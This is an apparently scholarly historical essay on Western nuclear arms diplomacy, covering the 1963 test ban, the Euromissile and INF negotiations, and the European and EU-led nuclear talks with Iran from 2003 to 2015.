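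Macmillan sent Kennedy a thirteen-page letter on 16 March. He saw "considerable progress" in the Soviet acceptance of inspection in principle, according to the State Department, and pointed out that the two sides were now only four inspections a year apart, with the Soviets offering three and the Americans wanting seven. Kennedy needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where many members thought seven was already too few. He would not come down to three, but in April he joined Macmillan in a letter proposing that senior envoys go to Moscow.

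When the envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev on 15 July, he withdrew his offer of inspections. They replied that their governments would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water as a first step. Such a ban needed no inspectors, and the Western governments had long been willing to accept it as an alternative, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), which is based on interviews with American diplomats. The three governments signed the treaty twenty-one days after the talks began.

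Macmillan's press secretary, Harold Evans, later gave Macmillan most of the credit for the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Macmillan does deserve much of the credit for its timing, because he kept pressing for the Moscow meeting when Kennedy was pessimistic. By the end of November Macmillan had resigned and Kennedy was dead, so a six-month delay might have endangered the treaty. Macmillan had much less influence on its terms. He had spent four years trying to narrow the gap over inspections, but the treaty left out the underground tests that the inspections were meant to detect.

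### Schmidt's lecture and NATO's missiles

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach almost all of Western Europe but not the United States. The superpowers' talks on strategic arms did not cover it. West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt raised the problem in a lecture at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London on 28 October 1977. He argued that if the superpowers' strategic forces offset each other, the Soviet advantage inside Europe would matter more (Schmidt 1977). Many West Germans doubted that an American president would risk one of his own cities to save one of theirs.

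The review essay *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement* attributes NATO's later decision to deploy new missiles largely to this warning, which probably overstates its influence. Geiger points out in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* that NATO had been urging new nuclear weapons since the mid-1970s, whatever the Soviets did with the SS-20. Schmidt gave an existing military plan a political purpose. His party cared deeply about détente, so he could not support new missiles without an offer to negotiate.

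NATO's foreign and defence ministers decided in Brussels on 12 December 1979 to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, each with one warhead, from late 1983. They also agreed that, in the meantime, Washington would offer Moscow talks that might make the deployment unnecessary. The United States would withdraw 1,000 older warheads from Europe, and the 572 new ones would count towards the reduced total.

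Five European governments had leverage because the missiles needed sites. West Germany would host all the Pershing IIs and share the cruise missiles with Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Schmidt insisted that West Germany not be the only country on the continent to take missiles. Italy's approval, which Press (1979) reported from Rome a week before the Brussels meeting, met that condition.

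The ministers also created a special consultative body on arms control (NATO, *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers*, 1979), where American officials discussed their negotiating positions with the allies. The allies had no veto, but a government that disliked the American position could delay deploying missiles on its territory. The Belgian and Dutch governments put off their final decisions until 1985.

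The main proposals over the next eight years were:

| Date | Proposal | American missiles | Soviet missiles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan's "zero option" | No deployment | No SS-20s, SS-4s or SS-5s | Moscow refused |
| July 1982 | Nitze and Kvitsinsky | 75 cruise missile launchers, no Pershing IIs | 75 SS-20s in Europe | Both capitals refused |
| March 1983 | Interim agreement | Equal number of warheads | Equal number of warheads worldwide | Moscow refused |
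| October 1986 | Reykjavik summit | None in Europe, 100 warheads in the United States | None in Europe, 100 warheads in Soviet Asia | Lost when the summit failed |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | None | None | Signed |

### From Moscow to the zero option

At first the Soviet government refused to negotiate unless NATO gave up its decision to deploy new missiles. Schmidt went to Moscow on 30 June 1980, six months after the invasion of Afghanistan. President Carter, fearing that Schmidt would offer to freeze the deployment, had sent him a warning letter, and the two men quarrelled over it in Venice. In Moscow, Brezhnev agreed to talk without the precondition. American and Soviet officials met in Geneva that October, but the talks lapsed after Carter lost the presidential election a few weeks later. Schmidt had brought the two sides together sooner than they would have managed alone, but the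 talks achieved little.

The Reagan administration was in no hurry to resume arms talks. In *The Future of the Atlantic Alliance*, a lecture he gave after leaving office, Schmidt (1984) complained of a "two-year-long neglect of arms limitation negotiations". Throughout 1981 his government lobbied for a zero option, under which NATO would deploy no intermediate-range missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Reagan adopted it on 18 November.

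Some of Reagan's officials supported his proposal because they expected the Soviets to reject it. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told the National Security Council in October that the Soviets would certainly do so and that the Americans would look like the "White Hats", according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze. Geiger calls this a "weird coalition" between Bonn and Washington's opponents of arms control. The hawks might still have won the argument without the West Germans, but the proposal would have been harder to present as an allied position.

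Brezhnev came to Bonn a few days later. Schmidt told him that Reagan was not a warmonger and really wanted to negotiate. "I know what you are saying," Brezhnev replied, "but I don't believe it" (Time, *Diplomacy*).

### The walk in the woods

By the summer of 1982 the Geneva talks had stalled. In July, without White House clearance, Nitze took the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, for a walk in the hills near the city and showed him papers setting out a compromise. The Soviet Union would keep a limited number of SS-20s, and the United States would deploy cruise missiles but no Pershing IIs.

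An official there wrote that Nitze had "strayed way off the reservation". Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official and once Nitze's protégé, persuaded Weinberger to fight the plan, and Reagan decided to keep the Pershing IIs. Moscow also rejected the plan, probably hoping to end up with no American missiles in Europe, according to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*. Edward Rowny, who led the American delegation on strategic arms, was "greatly relieved". In his recollections, published in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the Soviets rejected it first.

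Nobody consulted Bonn about the compromise, although the Pershing IIs were to be deployed only in West Germany. Schmidt was then losing his party's support over the missiles, and parliament replaced him with Helmut Kohl on 1 October. Schmidt later said he would have accepted the compromise. The public learned the details only in January 1983. His approval could not have produced a treaty while Moscow was refusing, but pressure from allies might have kept the proposal alive in Washington. NATO's consultative group did not help because it discussed official American positions, and the compromise never became one.

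### Voters and missiles

The Soviet government had good reason to wait. Each country due to take missiles would hold an election first, and Moscow was betting that at least one would drop out, as a retired American diplomat wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2012). Soviet leaders, who had tried to divide Western governments inside the CSCE, now appealed directly to the public in those countries.

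The peace movement was mostly home-grown and drew on a real fear of nuclear war, though the KGB tried to infiltrate it. West German Communists were behind the Krefeld Appeal of November 1980, which called on Bonn to withdraw its consent to the missiles, but most of the more than four million people who had signed it by 1983 were not Communists. In January 1983, seven weeks before a general election, Gromyko spent four days in West Germany. He warned that West Germany was the only country due to receive the Pershing II, which could hit targets deep inside the Soviet Union within minutes. President Mitterrand of France, a Socialist, undercut the German Social Democrats by speaking for deployment in the Bundestag the same month, and Kohl won the election in March.

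Public opposition also gave European leaders an argument in Washington. In November 1982, Kohl told Reagan that West Germany would take its missiles even if every other European country pulled out. He gave up Schmidt's condition and a good deal of leverage, but he could still say that voters needed to see the Americans trying to compromise. His government lobbied for an interim agreement, and Reagan offered one in March 1983. After protesters attacked Kohl's and Vice-President George Bush's motorcade in Krefeld that June, Bush advised Reagan to do everything possible to ease Kohl's problems while keeping to the deployment schedule.

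The Soviets made their last attempt on 17 November, when their ambassadors delivered letters in London, The Hague, Brussels, Rome and Bonn claiming that Nitze had offered to cancel the whole deployment if Moscow cut its SS-20s in Europe to 120. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* suggested this might have caused confusion in the West German parliament if it had worked. On 22 November, after a 23-hour debate, the Bundestag approved the missiles. The Soviet delegation left Geneva the next day and stayed away for more than a year.

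Schmidt had fought the peace movement, but in 1984 he asked his American audience to understand it. He said that West Germany, a country about the size of Utah, already had five thousand nuclear weapons on its soil, and that no strategy would last in a democracy if it threatened to destroy what it was meant to defend.

### Thatcher at Camp David

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to a far broader agreement than Europeans had expected. Reagan had proposed abolishing all ballistic missiles within ten years. The summit failed because he would not accept limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile defence programme.

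The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was alarmed even though the deal had failed. Britain was about to buy Trident, an American ballistic missile, for its own nuclear force, and it was hard to see how Britain could keep it if the Americans abolished their ballistic missiles. She also had an election coming. *My Meeting with Prime Minister Thatcher* (Cooper, 1986), a secret American note, records her "extreme concern" about European security, NATO and, as she said bluntly, her own political position.

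Before Thatcher visited Reagan at Camp David, her adviser Charles Powell gave her speaking notes and a draft of the press statement the British wanted issued at the end. In the notes (Powell, 1986, *Camp David*), she was to tell Reagan first that he had been "absolutely right" not to bargain away his missile defences, and only then raise what the British wanted changed. The British supported an agreement on intermediate-range missiles but preferred one that left some American missiles in Europe.

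On 15 November 1986, Margaret Thatcher read out a statement she had agreed with Reagan at Camp David. It gave priority to an agreement on intermediate-range missiles with limits on shorter-range ones, a 50 per cent cut in the superpowers' strategic weapons over five years, and a ban on chemical weapons. Reagan also confirmed his support for Britain's purchase of Trident. The Times' *Commentary* noted that the statement "conspicuously omitted" his proposal to abolish ballistic missiles. Within three weeks, the foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, described the Camp David priorities to Parliament as the policy of the whole NATO alliance (Hansard, 1986).

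Britain's nuclear force gave Thatcher a reason to go to Camp David, and Reagan listened because he needed allied support. The deal would probably have failed without her, since American military leaders and many members of Congress also disliked the proposal. She got a public promise on Trident and a shorter list of aims that other allies could support, but she did not get her way on the missiles in Europe.

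### Waiting for Bonn

In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to separate the intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over missile defence. In April he also offered to abolish missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The second offer split Kohl's coalition. The foreign minister, Genscher, wanted to accept it, but many Christian Democrats objected that the remaining weapons would be short-range ones that could explode only on German soil, east or west of the border. Their slogan was "the shorter the range, the deader the Germans".

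Opponents of the offer in Bonn looked for allies in London and Paris but found none who would keep opposing it. Thatcher disliked the offer, but her defence secretary endorsed it in May, a few weeks before the British general election. Mitterrand was willing to accept it. The United States told Soviet negotiators that it had to consult its allies before replying. Kohl's government accepted on 1 June, with conditions about further disarmament, and NATO's ministers adopted nearly the same wording eleven days later. The superpowers had waited about eight weeks, largely for Kohl's coalition to settle its internal disagreement.

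### Seventy-two old missiles

The remaining German issue was West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which had a range of about 750 kilometres and whose nuclear warheads were under American control. In late April Soviet negotiators demanded that the treaty cover them. The Americans refused because the talks concerned only American and Soviet weapons, a rule that also kept British and French forces out. In June Reagan assured Kohl that the question was "off the table".

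The Soviets kept pressing Bonn. In July the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, asked Genscher what might help Bonn give up the missiles voluntarily, and suggested that Moscow could scrap the last 100 warheads it had planned to keep in Asia. Gorbachev announced that concession two weeks later. On 18 August Kvitsinsky, by then ambassador in Bonn, visited Genscher on holiday in the south of France, warned him that the whole treaty was at risk, and passed on Shevardnadze's suggestion that Bonn take the initiative.

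Genscher won over some leading Christian Democrats, then persuaded Kohl. On 26 August Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had ratified and carried out a verifiable treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Offers to Sweep Away Key Obstacle to Arms Pact*. He had consulted neither NATO nor his Bavarian coalition partners, who withdrew their ministers from the cabinet for several weeks. The White House welcomed the offer the same day but repeated that the German missiles were not a subject for the superpower talks (Reagan Library, 1987). Moscow called it a "change for the better" but still wanted an American commitment on the warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Warm to W. German Missile Offer*. The Americans and Soviets agreed in principle in September and signed the INF Treaty on 8 December. The treaty eliminated 846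 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, according to ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016).

*Implementing the INF-Treaty* argues that agreement became possible only after Kohl's declaration. That may overstate its importance, since the West German missiles were due to wear out in the early 1990s and it is hard to believe that Gorbachev would have given up the treaty over them. The West German ambassador in Washington also suspected that Secretary of State George Shultz might sacrifice the missiles anyway. But that would have meant bargaining away an ally's weapons, and Britain and France would have wondered whether theirs were next. A separate promise from Bonn gave Moscow the result it wanted while the United States kept to its rule against negotiating over allies' weapons.

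The Bundestag's 1983 vote probably mattered more to the treaty than Kohl's offer did. Without the Pershing IIs, the Americans would have had little to trade for the SS-20s, and Rowny thought they would never have got a satisfactory agreement. Gorbachev might have cut the SS-20s anyway to save money and improve relations with the West, but he would have had no obvious reason to scrap all of them.

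## Britain, France and Germany negotiate with Iran, 2003–2005

From 2003 to 2005 Britain, France and Germany, a group that became known as the E3, negotiated with Iran over its nuclear programme while the United States refused to take part. This reversed the roles of the 1980s missile talks, in which the Americans negotiated and the Europeans tried to influence them.

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium. Iran had not told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN. The United States had no diplomatic relations with Iran, and President George W. Bush had recently placed it in an "axis of evil" with Iraq and North Korea. In March 2003 American and British forces invaded Iraq despite strong French and German opposition. Two months later the Swiss ambassador in Tehran passed on what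 he described as an Iranian offer to discuss issues ranging from the nuclear programme to terrorism. The Bush administration dismissed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013* (2023).

### From reactor fuel to a bomb

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction in an ordinary power station or a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. To enrich uranium, engineers convert it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it through centrifuges, tubes that spin so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each machine separates the two only slightly, so hundreds or thousands have to work in sequence.

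Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. The gap is smaller than these percentages suggest, because making reactor fuel already removes about four-fifths of the uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent contains about 28. The same centrifuges can remove most of the rest. Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, said in a speech to a council of officials in Tehran that having this technology "almost means" being able to make nuclear weapons, if a country has the political will (*Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and the IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, Rowhani, 2004).

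The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows its members, including Iran, to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under IAEA inspection. The Europeans wanted Iran to give up enrichment, which was legal in itself, on the grounds that Iran had hidden the work.

### Three ministers in Tehran

In the summer of 2003 the three foreign ministers, Jack Straw, Dominique de Villepin and Joschka Fischer, wrote to the Iranian government proposing a way out of the dispute. Among other things, they asked Iran to stop trying to make its own nuclear fuel. Robert Cooper, a British diplomat who later worked on the talks for the EU, told MPs that Washington knew about the letter but that talking to Iran was not American policy. His evidence, in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *UK policy towards Iran* (2014), suggests that the three governments were thinking mainly about Iraq and wanted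 to start a political process with Iran before anyone took military action.

Acting together also helped the three governments mend their quarrel. La Guardia (2003), in *How Straw defied the US hawks*, reported from Straw's plane that the ministers had "found safety in numbers in dealing with Washington". They could present a united front to Tehran and make it harder for the Bush administration to draw any of them into another war.

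That September the IAEA's Board of Governors demanded a full account of Iran's past nuclear work by the end of October. Rouhani explained in his speech that a complete account might reveal enough for the Board to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions, while an incomplete one would breach the Board's demand. Hiding past work was also becoming difficult, because China and Russia had reported their dealings with Iran to the IAEA and the agency had obtained a student's dissertation that described a secret test.

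Some officials in Tehran argued that the Europeans could not stand up to Washington, and others doubted that three such important ministers would travel together. The leadership invited the ministers anyway. They arrived on 21 October 2003 without an agreed text, and the talks ran until mid-afternoon. During a stand-off, Rouhani left to make a telephone call and came back ready to agree. Straw told IranWire that the Iranians had needed to consult the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

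In the joint statement, reprinted as the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Tehran Declaration* (2003), Iran promised full cooperation with the IAEA and agreed to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It also agreed to suspend "all uranium enrichment and reprocessing activities as defined by the IAEA". Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and plutonium, like enriched uranium, can be used to make a bomb. The ministers recognised Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and said it could expect easier access to modern technology once their concerns were resolved.

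The promise that mattered most to Rouhani was only implicit in the text. By his account, the ministers agreed to resist American pressure to send the case to the Security Council. They kept their word at the Board meeting in November, when Britain opposed the United States on the issue, which Rouhani called "beautiful to see". He also claimed that Iran's leaders had already decided to take all the promised steps, with or without a deal. If so, the E3 made their promise in return for steps Iran would have taken anyway. But Rouhani was defending himself against critics at home, so he had good reason to say he had given nothing away.

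### What counted as suspension

Five days after the ministers left, an Iranian spokesman said that Iran could end the suspension whenever it thought it necessary, according to Dawn's *Iran suspends enrichment* (2003). The more immediate problem was the word "activities", which Iran took to mean running centrifuges but not making them. It kept building centrifuges and completing the plant at Esfahan that would turn uranium into gas. Cooper thought the Iranians followed the letter of the agreement exactly but were "far from following its spirit".

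In February 2004 the two sides agreed in Brussels to extend the suspension to making and assembling centrifuges. Rouhani said the Europeans had promised in return to get Iran off the Board's agenda by June. When that did not happen, Iran resumed making and assembling parts. It built some 350 centrifuges in about a year, according to RFE/RL.

Iranian officials also kept information from their own negotiators. Hossein Mousavian, who led the talks with the Europeans under Rouhani, wrote in his memoirs that in 2003 the team did not know Iran had drawings of an advanced centrifuge from Pakistan (Slavin, 2012, *Former Iranian Negotiator Faults His Nations Nuclear Diplomacy*). Inspectors then found traces of highly enriched uranium, which surprised Rouhani too. Some of the machines Iran had bought were second-hand. Each discovery embarrassed the E3, who were vouching for Iran against American accusations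 of lying.

### The Paris Agreement

In November 2004, with another Board meeting approaching, the two sides negotiated a tighter text. The *Paris Agreement* (2004), which the IAEA circulated as document INFCIRC/637, replaced the earlier vague wording with a list of activities Iran would stop. Iran would no longer make, import, assemble, install, test or operate centrifuges, and it would stop all plutonium separation work and all uranium conversion, with IAEA inspectors checking that it did. Javier Solana, the EU's High Representative for foreign policy, supported the agreement, so the talks now involved the EU as well as the three governments.

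The European side accepted that the suspension was "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". Iran would maintain it while the two sides negotiated long-term arrangements. These had to include "objective guarantees" that Iran's programme was peaceful. In return, they had to include "firm guarantees" of nuclear, technological and economic cooperation and "firm commitments" on security. A steering committee would supervise three working groups and hear their reports within three months.

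Iran kept producing uranium gas until 22 November, although the IAEA Board had asked it in September to stop (IAEA 2004). It then asked to keep 20 centrifuges running for research, which nearly wrecked the agreement. IRNA, Iran's state news agency, described the agreement as unravelling. Twenty centrifuges were too few to produce a useful amount of enriched uranium, but Britain refused the request because it had mastered the technology with fewer, as Peter Jenkins, its ambassador to the IAEA, later explained. Iran then dropped the request.

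Neither side had defined an "objective guarantee." The E3 thought only a permanent end to Iranian enrichment would be adequate, while for Iran, limits and inspections on a working plant were enough. Iran had the better case on the wording, since it had agreed to a "suspension" that was voluntary and lasted only as long as the talks. But the E3 could argue that ordinary inspections had failed to reveal Natanz, so a guarantee had to go further.

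The negotiators of the 1971 Berlin agreement had also left a disputed term undefined, but this did little harm because travellers could use the roads whatever diplomats called the city. The term left undefined in Paris described the main thing Iran had to deliver.

### Spare parts from Washington

The United States offered its first support for the European talks in March 2005, after Bush had visited Europe. In *U.S. Support for the EU-3* (Rice, 2005), Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced that Washington would drop its objection to Iran's application to join the World Trade Organization and would consider licences for civilian aircraft parts case by case.

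These were small concessions. Washington had blocked Iran's application at least 20 times, but dropping the veto only let Iran begin a long entry process, and the offer did not cover new Boeing aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Softens Stance on Iran*. In return, the Europeans agreed to back the threat of UN sanctions if Iran refused to give way, according to Oxford Analytica's *US involvement boosts nuclear talks hopes*. An Iranian spokesman answered that "no pressure, bribe, or threat" would make Iran give up its nuclear technology (RFE/RL quoted him the next day). Rice stressed that she was supporting European diplomacy, and the Americans still did not join the talks.

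### Iran's small plant

At a steering committee meeting at the French foreign ministry in Paris on 23 March 2005, Iran's delegation, led by Mohammad Javad Zarif, presented a plan for enriching uranium under tight limits. Iran would immediately turn all its enriched uranium into fuel rods, which would make it very hard to use in a bomb, and would allow inspectors to stay on site permanently. "All of us were impressed by the proposal," Jenkins, who was there, recalled in IPS's *U.S. Rejected 2005 Iranian Offer Ensuring No Nuclear Weapons* (2012), an article about Mousavian's memoirs. After a break to discuss it, the Europeans said they needed more time. Diplomats told the journalist Andrew Beatty that the offer was "obviously well thought through", but one added that the only real guarantee was for Iran to give up making fuel.

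According to Mousavian, the French ambassador in Tehran, François Nicoullaud, told him on 12 April that enrichment in Iran was an American "red line which the EU cannot cross". Mousavian tried again in the European capitals, proposing that Iran run 3,000 centrifuges and export everything they produced. His German counterpart encouraged him, but the British official John Sawers answered that Washington would not accept a single working centrifuge in Iran.

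The main written proposals that year were these:

| 2005 | From | Enrichment in Iran | Protection against a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Iran | Limited expansion | All enriched uranium made into fuel rods; inspectors always on site |
| 29 April | Iran | About 3,000 centrifuges, introduced in phases | IAEA surveillance; no reprocessing |
| 18 July | Iran | Limited at first, with talks on full operation | Uranium gas exported; special IAEA monitoring |
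| 5 August | E3 | None | Fuel supplied from abroad |

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Proposal to the EU Falls Far Short of an Acceptable Agreement* (2005) set out the technical case against the small plant. The plant's 3,000 centrifuges could make two or three tonnes of reactor fuel a year, but the power station Russia was building at Bushehr would need 25 tonnes a year. Reconfigured to produce highly enriched uranium, the same machines could make enough for two or three bombs a year. Inspectors would notice the change but could not stop it. Three thousand was also the size of one block of the full Natanz plant, which would hold about 50,000 centrifuges, so Iran would learn what it needed to build the rest.

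These are serious objections to the April proposal. They apply less to Mousavian's plan, under which the enriched uranium would have left the country, though Iran would still have gained the experience.

### The offer of August 2005

Rouhani met the European ministers in Geneva on 25 May. According to Mousavian's book, quoted in openDemocracy's *US scuppered deal with Iran in 2005, says then British Foreign Minister*, he warned them three times that Iran would reject any proposal that excluded enrichment. The E3 promised a full offer by about the beginning of August. On 24 June, Iranians elected Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner, as president. Mousavian writes that the leadership had accepted his export plan only on condition that the Europeans agreed before the election.

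The offer of 5 August would bar Iran from enriching uranium. The full text is in the IAEA's *Communication dated 8 August 2005 received from the Resident Representatives* (INFCIRC/651, 2005). Iran would make a binding commitment to limit its nuclear fuel activities to light-water reactors, the most common type, whose used fuel is poorly suited to making bombs. It would also promise never to leave the NPT, return all used fuel to the supplier and stop building a heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could produce plutonium more easily than a light-water reactor.

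In return, the E3 would help store five years' worth of fuel in another country, in case a supplier cut Iran off for political reasons. Britain and France would repeat their 1995 promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, except in certain cases. The EU would declare Iran a long-term source of energy and try to conclude a trade agreement. The text also covered earthquake mapping, railways and tourism.

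Iran's obligations were specific, while many of the European ones were promises to discuss, explore or support. On nuclear technology, the E3 mainly promised not to obstruct companies bidding for contracts. Ministers would review the agreement every ten years, but any change would need the consent of both sides, so in practice the ban on enrichment would last until the Europeans agreed to lift it.

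Foreign Minister Kamal Kharrazi said the proposal had "no value" (PBS, *Iran Rejects European Proposal to End Its Nuclear Effort*, 2005). In its official reply, Iran called it an "insult on the Iranian nation" (Acronym Institute, *E3 Proposal to Iran, August 5, 2005*, 2005).

### Esfahan and the Security Council

On 1 August, before it had seen the offer, Iran told the IAEA that it would restart uranium conversion at Esfahan. A week later, workers began feeding uranium into the plant. Conversion produces the gas used in enrichment, and that gas was of no use for a bomb while the enrichment plant at Natanz stood idle. But conversion was among the activities Iran had agreed in Paris to suspend.

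Ahmadinejad took office on 3 August, so he did not begin the restart. Mousavian traces it to April, when Khamenei read his minutes of the conversation with Nicoullaud and told Rouhani to restart the plant. Iran then seems to have waited for the E3's offer as long as it thought the offer might allow some enrichment.

The Board expressed "serious concern" on 11 August. In September it found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement, relying on breaches that the IAEA had listed almost two years earlier. Britain and France, which had kept the case out of the Security Council in 2003, now led the effort to send it there. In October Russia offered Iran a share in an enrichment plant on Russian soil, without access to the centrifuges. Iran rejected the offer in March 2006, the same month the case reached the Council. The E3 made their next offer that June as part of a group of six powers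 that included the United States.

### Why the E3 could not get an agreement

Straw told the BBC in 2013 that the two sides could have settled the dispute in 2005 but for "major problems within the US administration". He told the House of Commons that the Americans held back their confidence-building measures "until it was too late" (Parallel Parliament, *Iran (UK Foreign Policy)*). Iran wanted aircraft, investment and security, and the United States could block the first two and was the main threat to the third. According to Cooper, no company would risk its American business for Iran, so the Europeans could not seriously discuss civil cooperation until Washington had agreed to it.

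Brandt could offer Moscow something only West Germany could give, recognition of the postwar eastern borders. The E3 had nothing equivalent to offer Iran, but they could influence whether its case went to the Security Council, and for two years that was enough to keep Iran talking.

But American policy does not explain all of it. Jenkins said that Britain's own objective was "to eliminate entirely Iran's enrichment capability", and that he knew in his heart London would refuse any plan that let Iran resume enrichment. Rouhani and Mousavian both claimed that France and Germany were ready to compromise and that Britain stopped them on America's behalf. They may be right about Germany, which was the most receptive to Mousavian. But both men were used to looking for differences among the Europeans, and Cooper placed British views very close to French ones.

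Another explanation is that Iran was only buying time. The best evidence for this comes from Rouhani, who said that Iran had agreed to suspend only the work in which it had no technical problems, and that "by creating a calm environment" it had been able to finish Esfahan. He also said that even fruitless talks would put off the Security Council for a year, and he cited Pakistan's bomb and Brazil's enrichment plant as facts the world had come to accept. The quotations are in The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*.

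He gave that speech on 1 November 2004, two weeks before the Paris Agreement, which closed Esfahan for more than eight months. The officials he was addressing thought he had conceded too much, and he told them that both sides might end up accepting less than they wanted. The suspension also gave the Europeans time. Zarif reminded Straw years later that Iran had fewer than 200 centrifuges during their negotiations and 18,800 after eight years of sanctions. The lower figure probably counts only installed machines, since Iran had built more, but the increase was still large.

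The E3 also mistook Iran's refusal to give up enrichment for an opening bid, and expected incentives and the threat of referral to the Security Council to change it. Jenkins admitted that in March 2005 they had not fully understood that Iran would not do so in return for anything they could offer. This mistake was within their control, unlike American policy.

It is harder to say whether the E3 missed a workable deal. Iran wanted at least 3,000 centrifuges, enough to worry careful negotiators, and its record of concealment made its promises less credible. But the E3 never offered a smaller number. A counter-proposal for a few hundred centrifuges, with all the enriched uranium sent abroad, would have shown whether Iran wanted recognition of its right to enrich or a plant it could quickly expand. Washington would probably have objected, and the E3 would then have had to decide how far to defy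 it. In 2015 the six powers accepted limited enrichment in Iran, which by then had about a hundred times as many centrifuges as in 2005.

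## The European Union as coordinator of the Iran deal, 2006–2015

In 2006 the United States, Russia and China joined Britain, France and Germany in trying to settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The six governments asked the EU's chief diplomat, the High Representative, to speak to Tehran for them. Javier Solana, Catherine Ashton and Federica Mogherini held the post in turn until the six and Iran agreed the JCPOA in July 2015. By then American and Iranian officials had been negotiating directly for more than two years. Participants' accounts differ on how much the EU contributed.

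### From three governments to six

Gérard Araud, who negotiated for France from 2006 to 2009, said in *A French View on the Iran Deal* (Davenport and Philipp 2016) that he had known from the beginning that there would be no agreement without American participation. He had drafted the first European letter to Iran in 2003. Russia would support the letter only if it asked Iran to "suspend" enrichment, and Britain only if it asked Iran to "stop". He chose Britain's wording because he saw Britain as a bridge to Washington. By 2006 the Europeans also needed Russia, because they wanted the Security Council to act and Russia and China could both veto its decisions.

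In January 2006 the six foreign ministers agreed in London that the IAEA should report Iran to the UN Security Council. On 31 May Condoleezza Rice said the United States would join the talks if Iran suspended enrichment. The six then agreed on an offer, and Solana took it to Tehran on 6 June. Iran did not suspend enrichment, and in December the Security Council imposed the first of four rounds of sanctions.

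Washington had a practical reason to accept a European spokesman, since it refused to meet Iranian officials until they suspended enrichment, while Solana could meet them at any time. Russia and China probably preferred a European to an American in the role, and joining the group let them soften the offers and the sanctions before either reached a vote. The High Representative was also a safe choice because he could promise Iran only what all six governments had approved.

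Ashton described the group in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center as a mixture of two kinds of diplomacy. It drew its authority from the Security Council but worked informally. Germany belonged to it because the talks had begun as a European initiative. Americans called the group the P5+1, after the five permanent members plus Germany, while Europeans called it the E3+3.

Araud thought the nuclear programme was probably the only Iranian issue on which the six could agree, which was one reason they left missiles out of the negotiation. He also recalled that Russian and Chinese diplomats worried constantly about creating a precedent for other countries. The final agreement addresses this concern with a clause stating that it sets no precedent.

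### Carrying offers and letters

Solana returned to Tehran in June 2008 with a revised offer and a letter that Rice and the other ministers had signed. The next month William Burns, a senior American diplomat, attended a meeting with the Iranians in Geneva, but it produced nothing. Araud said that no negotiation took place between 2006 and 2009, because the Iranians never discussed the terms of any proposal.

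Ashton, a British politician, succeeded Solana at the end of 2009. The EU's Lisbon treaty had just expanded the post, so The Irish Times (2023) describes it as new. Face-to-face talks stopped in January 2011, and for more than a year she kept in touch with the Iranian negotiator, Saeed Jalili, by letter. When meetings resumed in 2012, senior officials from the six governments agreed on a common position before each round, and Ashton presented it. Her deputy, Helga Schmid, met Jalili's deputy between rounds. In July 2012 Jalili's deputy brought Schmid a nine-stage plan for lifting sanctions, and the Iranian negotiator later disputed that it had existed, according to Laurent Fabius, then the French foreign minister, in *Inside the Iran Deal*.

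The six often had more trouble agreeing on a position than Ashton had passing it on. That September the Russian minister, Sergey Lavrov, cancelled a meeting in New York at the last minute. The official reason was illness, but Fabius suspected that Lavrov was annoyed with the E3 for calling for new EU sanctions. In November Russia and China proposed recognising Iran's right to enrich uranium and suspending the EU's oil embargo if Iran stopped enriching to 20 per cent. The Americans offered much less, and on 6 December the group approved a modest update of its existing offer.

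Uranium enriched to 20 per cent was the most urgent problem because reaching that level takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Uranium at 20 per cent contains about four atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, compared with 28 in reactor fuel. Iran was producing it at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

Ashton spent two years talking to the government of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad without expecting much progress. She thought the talks were still useful, because both sides learned how to discuss technical questions and could start quickly when a government that wanted to negotiate took over.

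### The oil embargo

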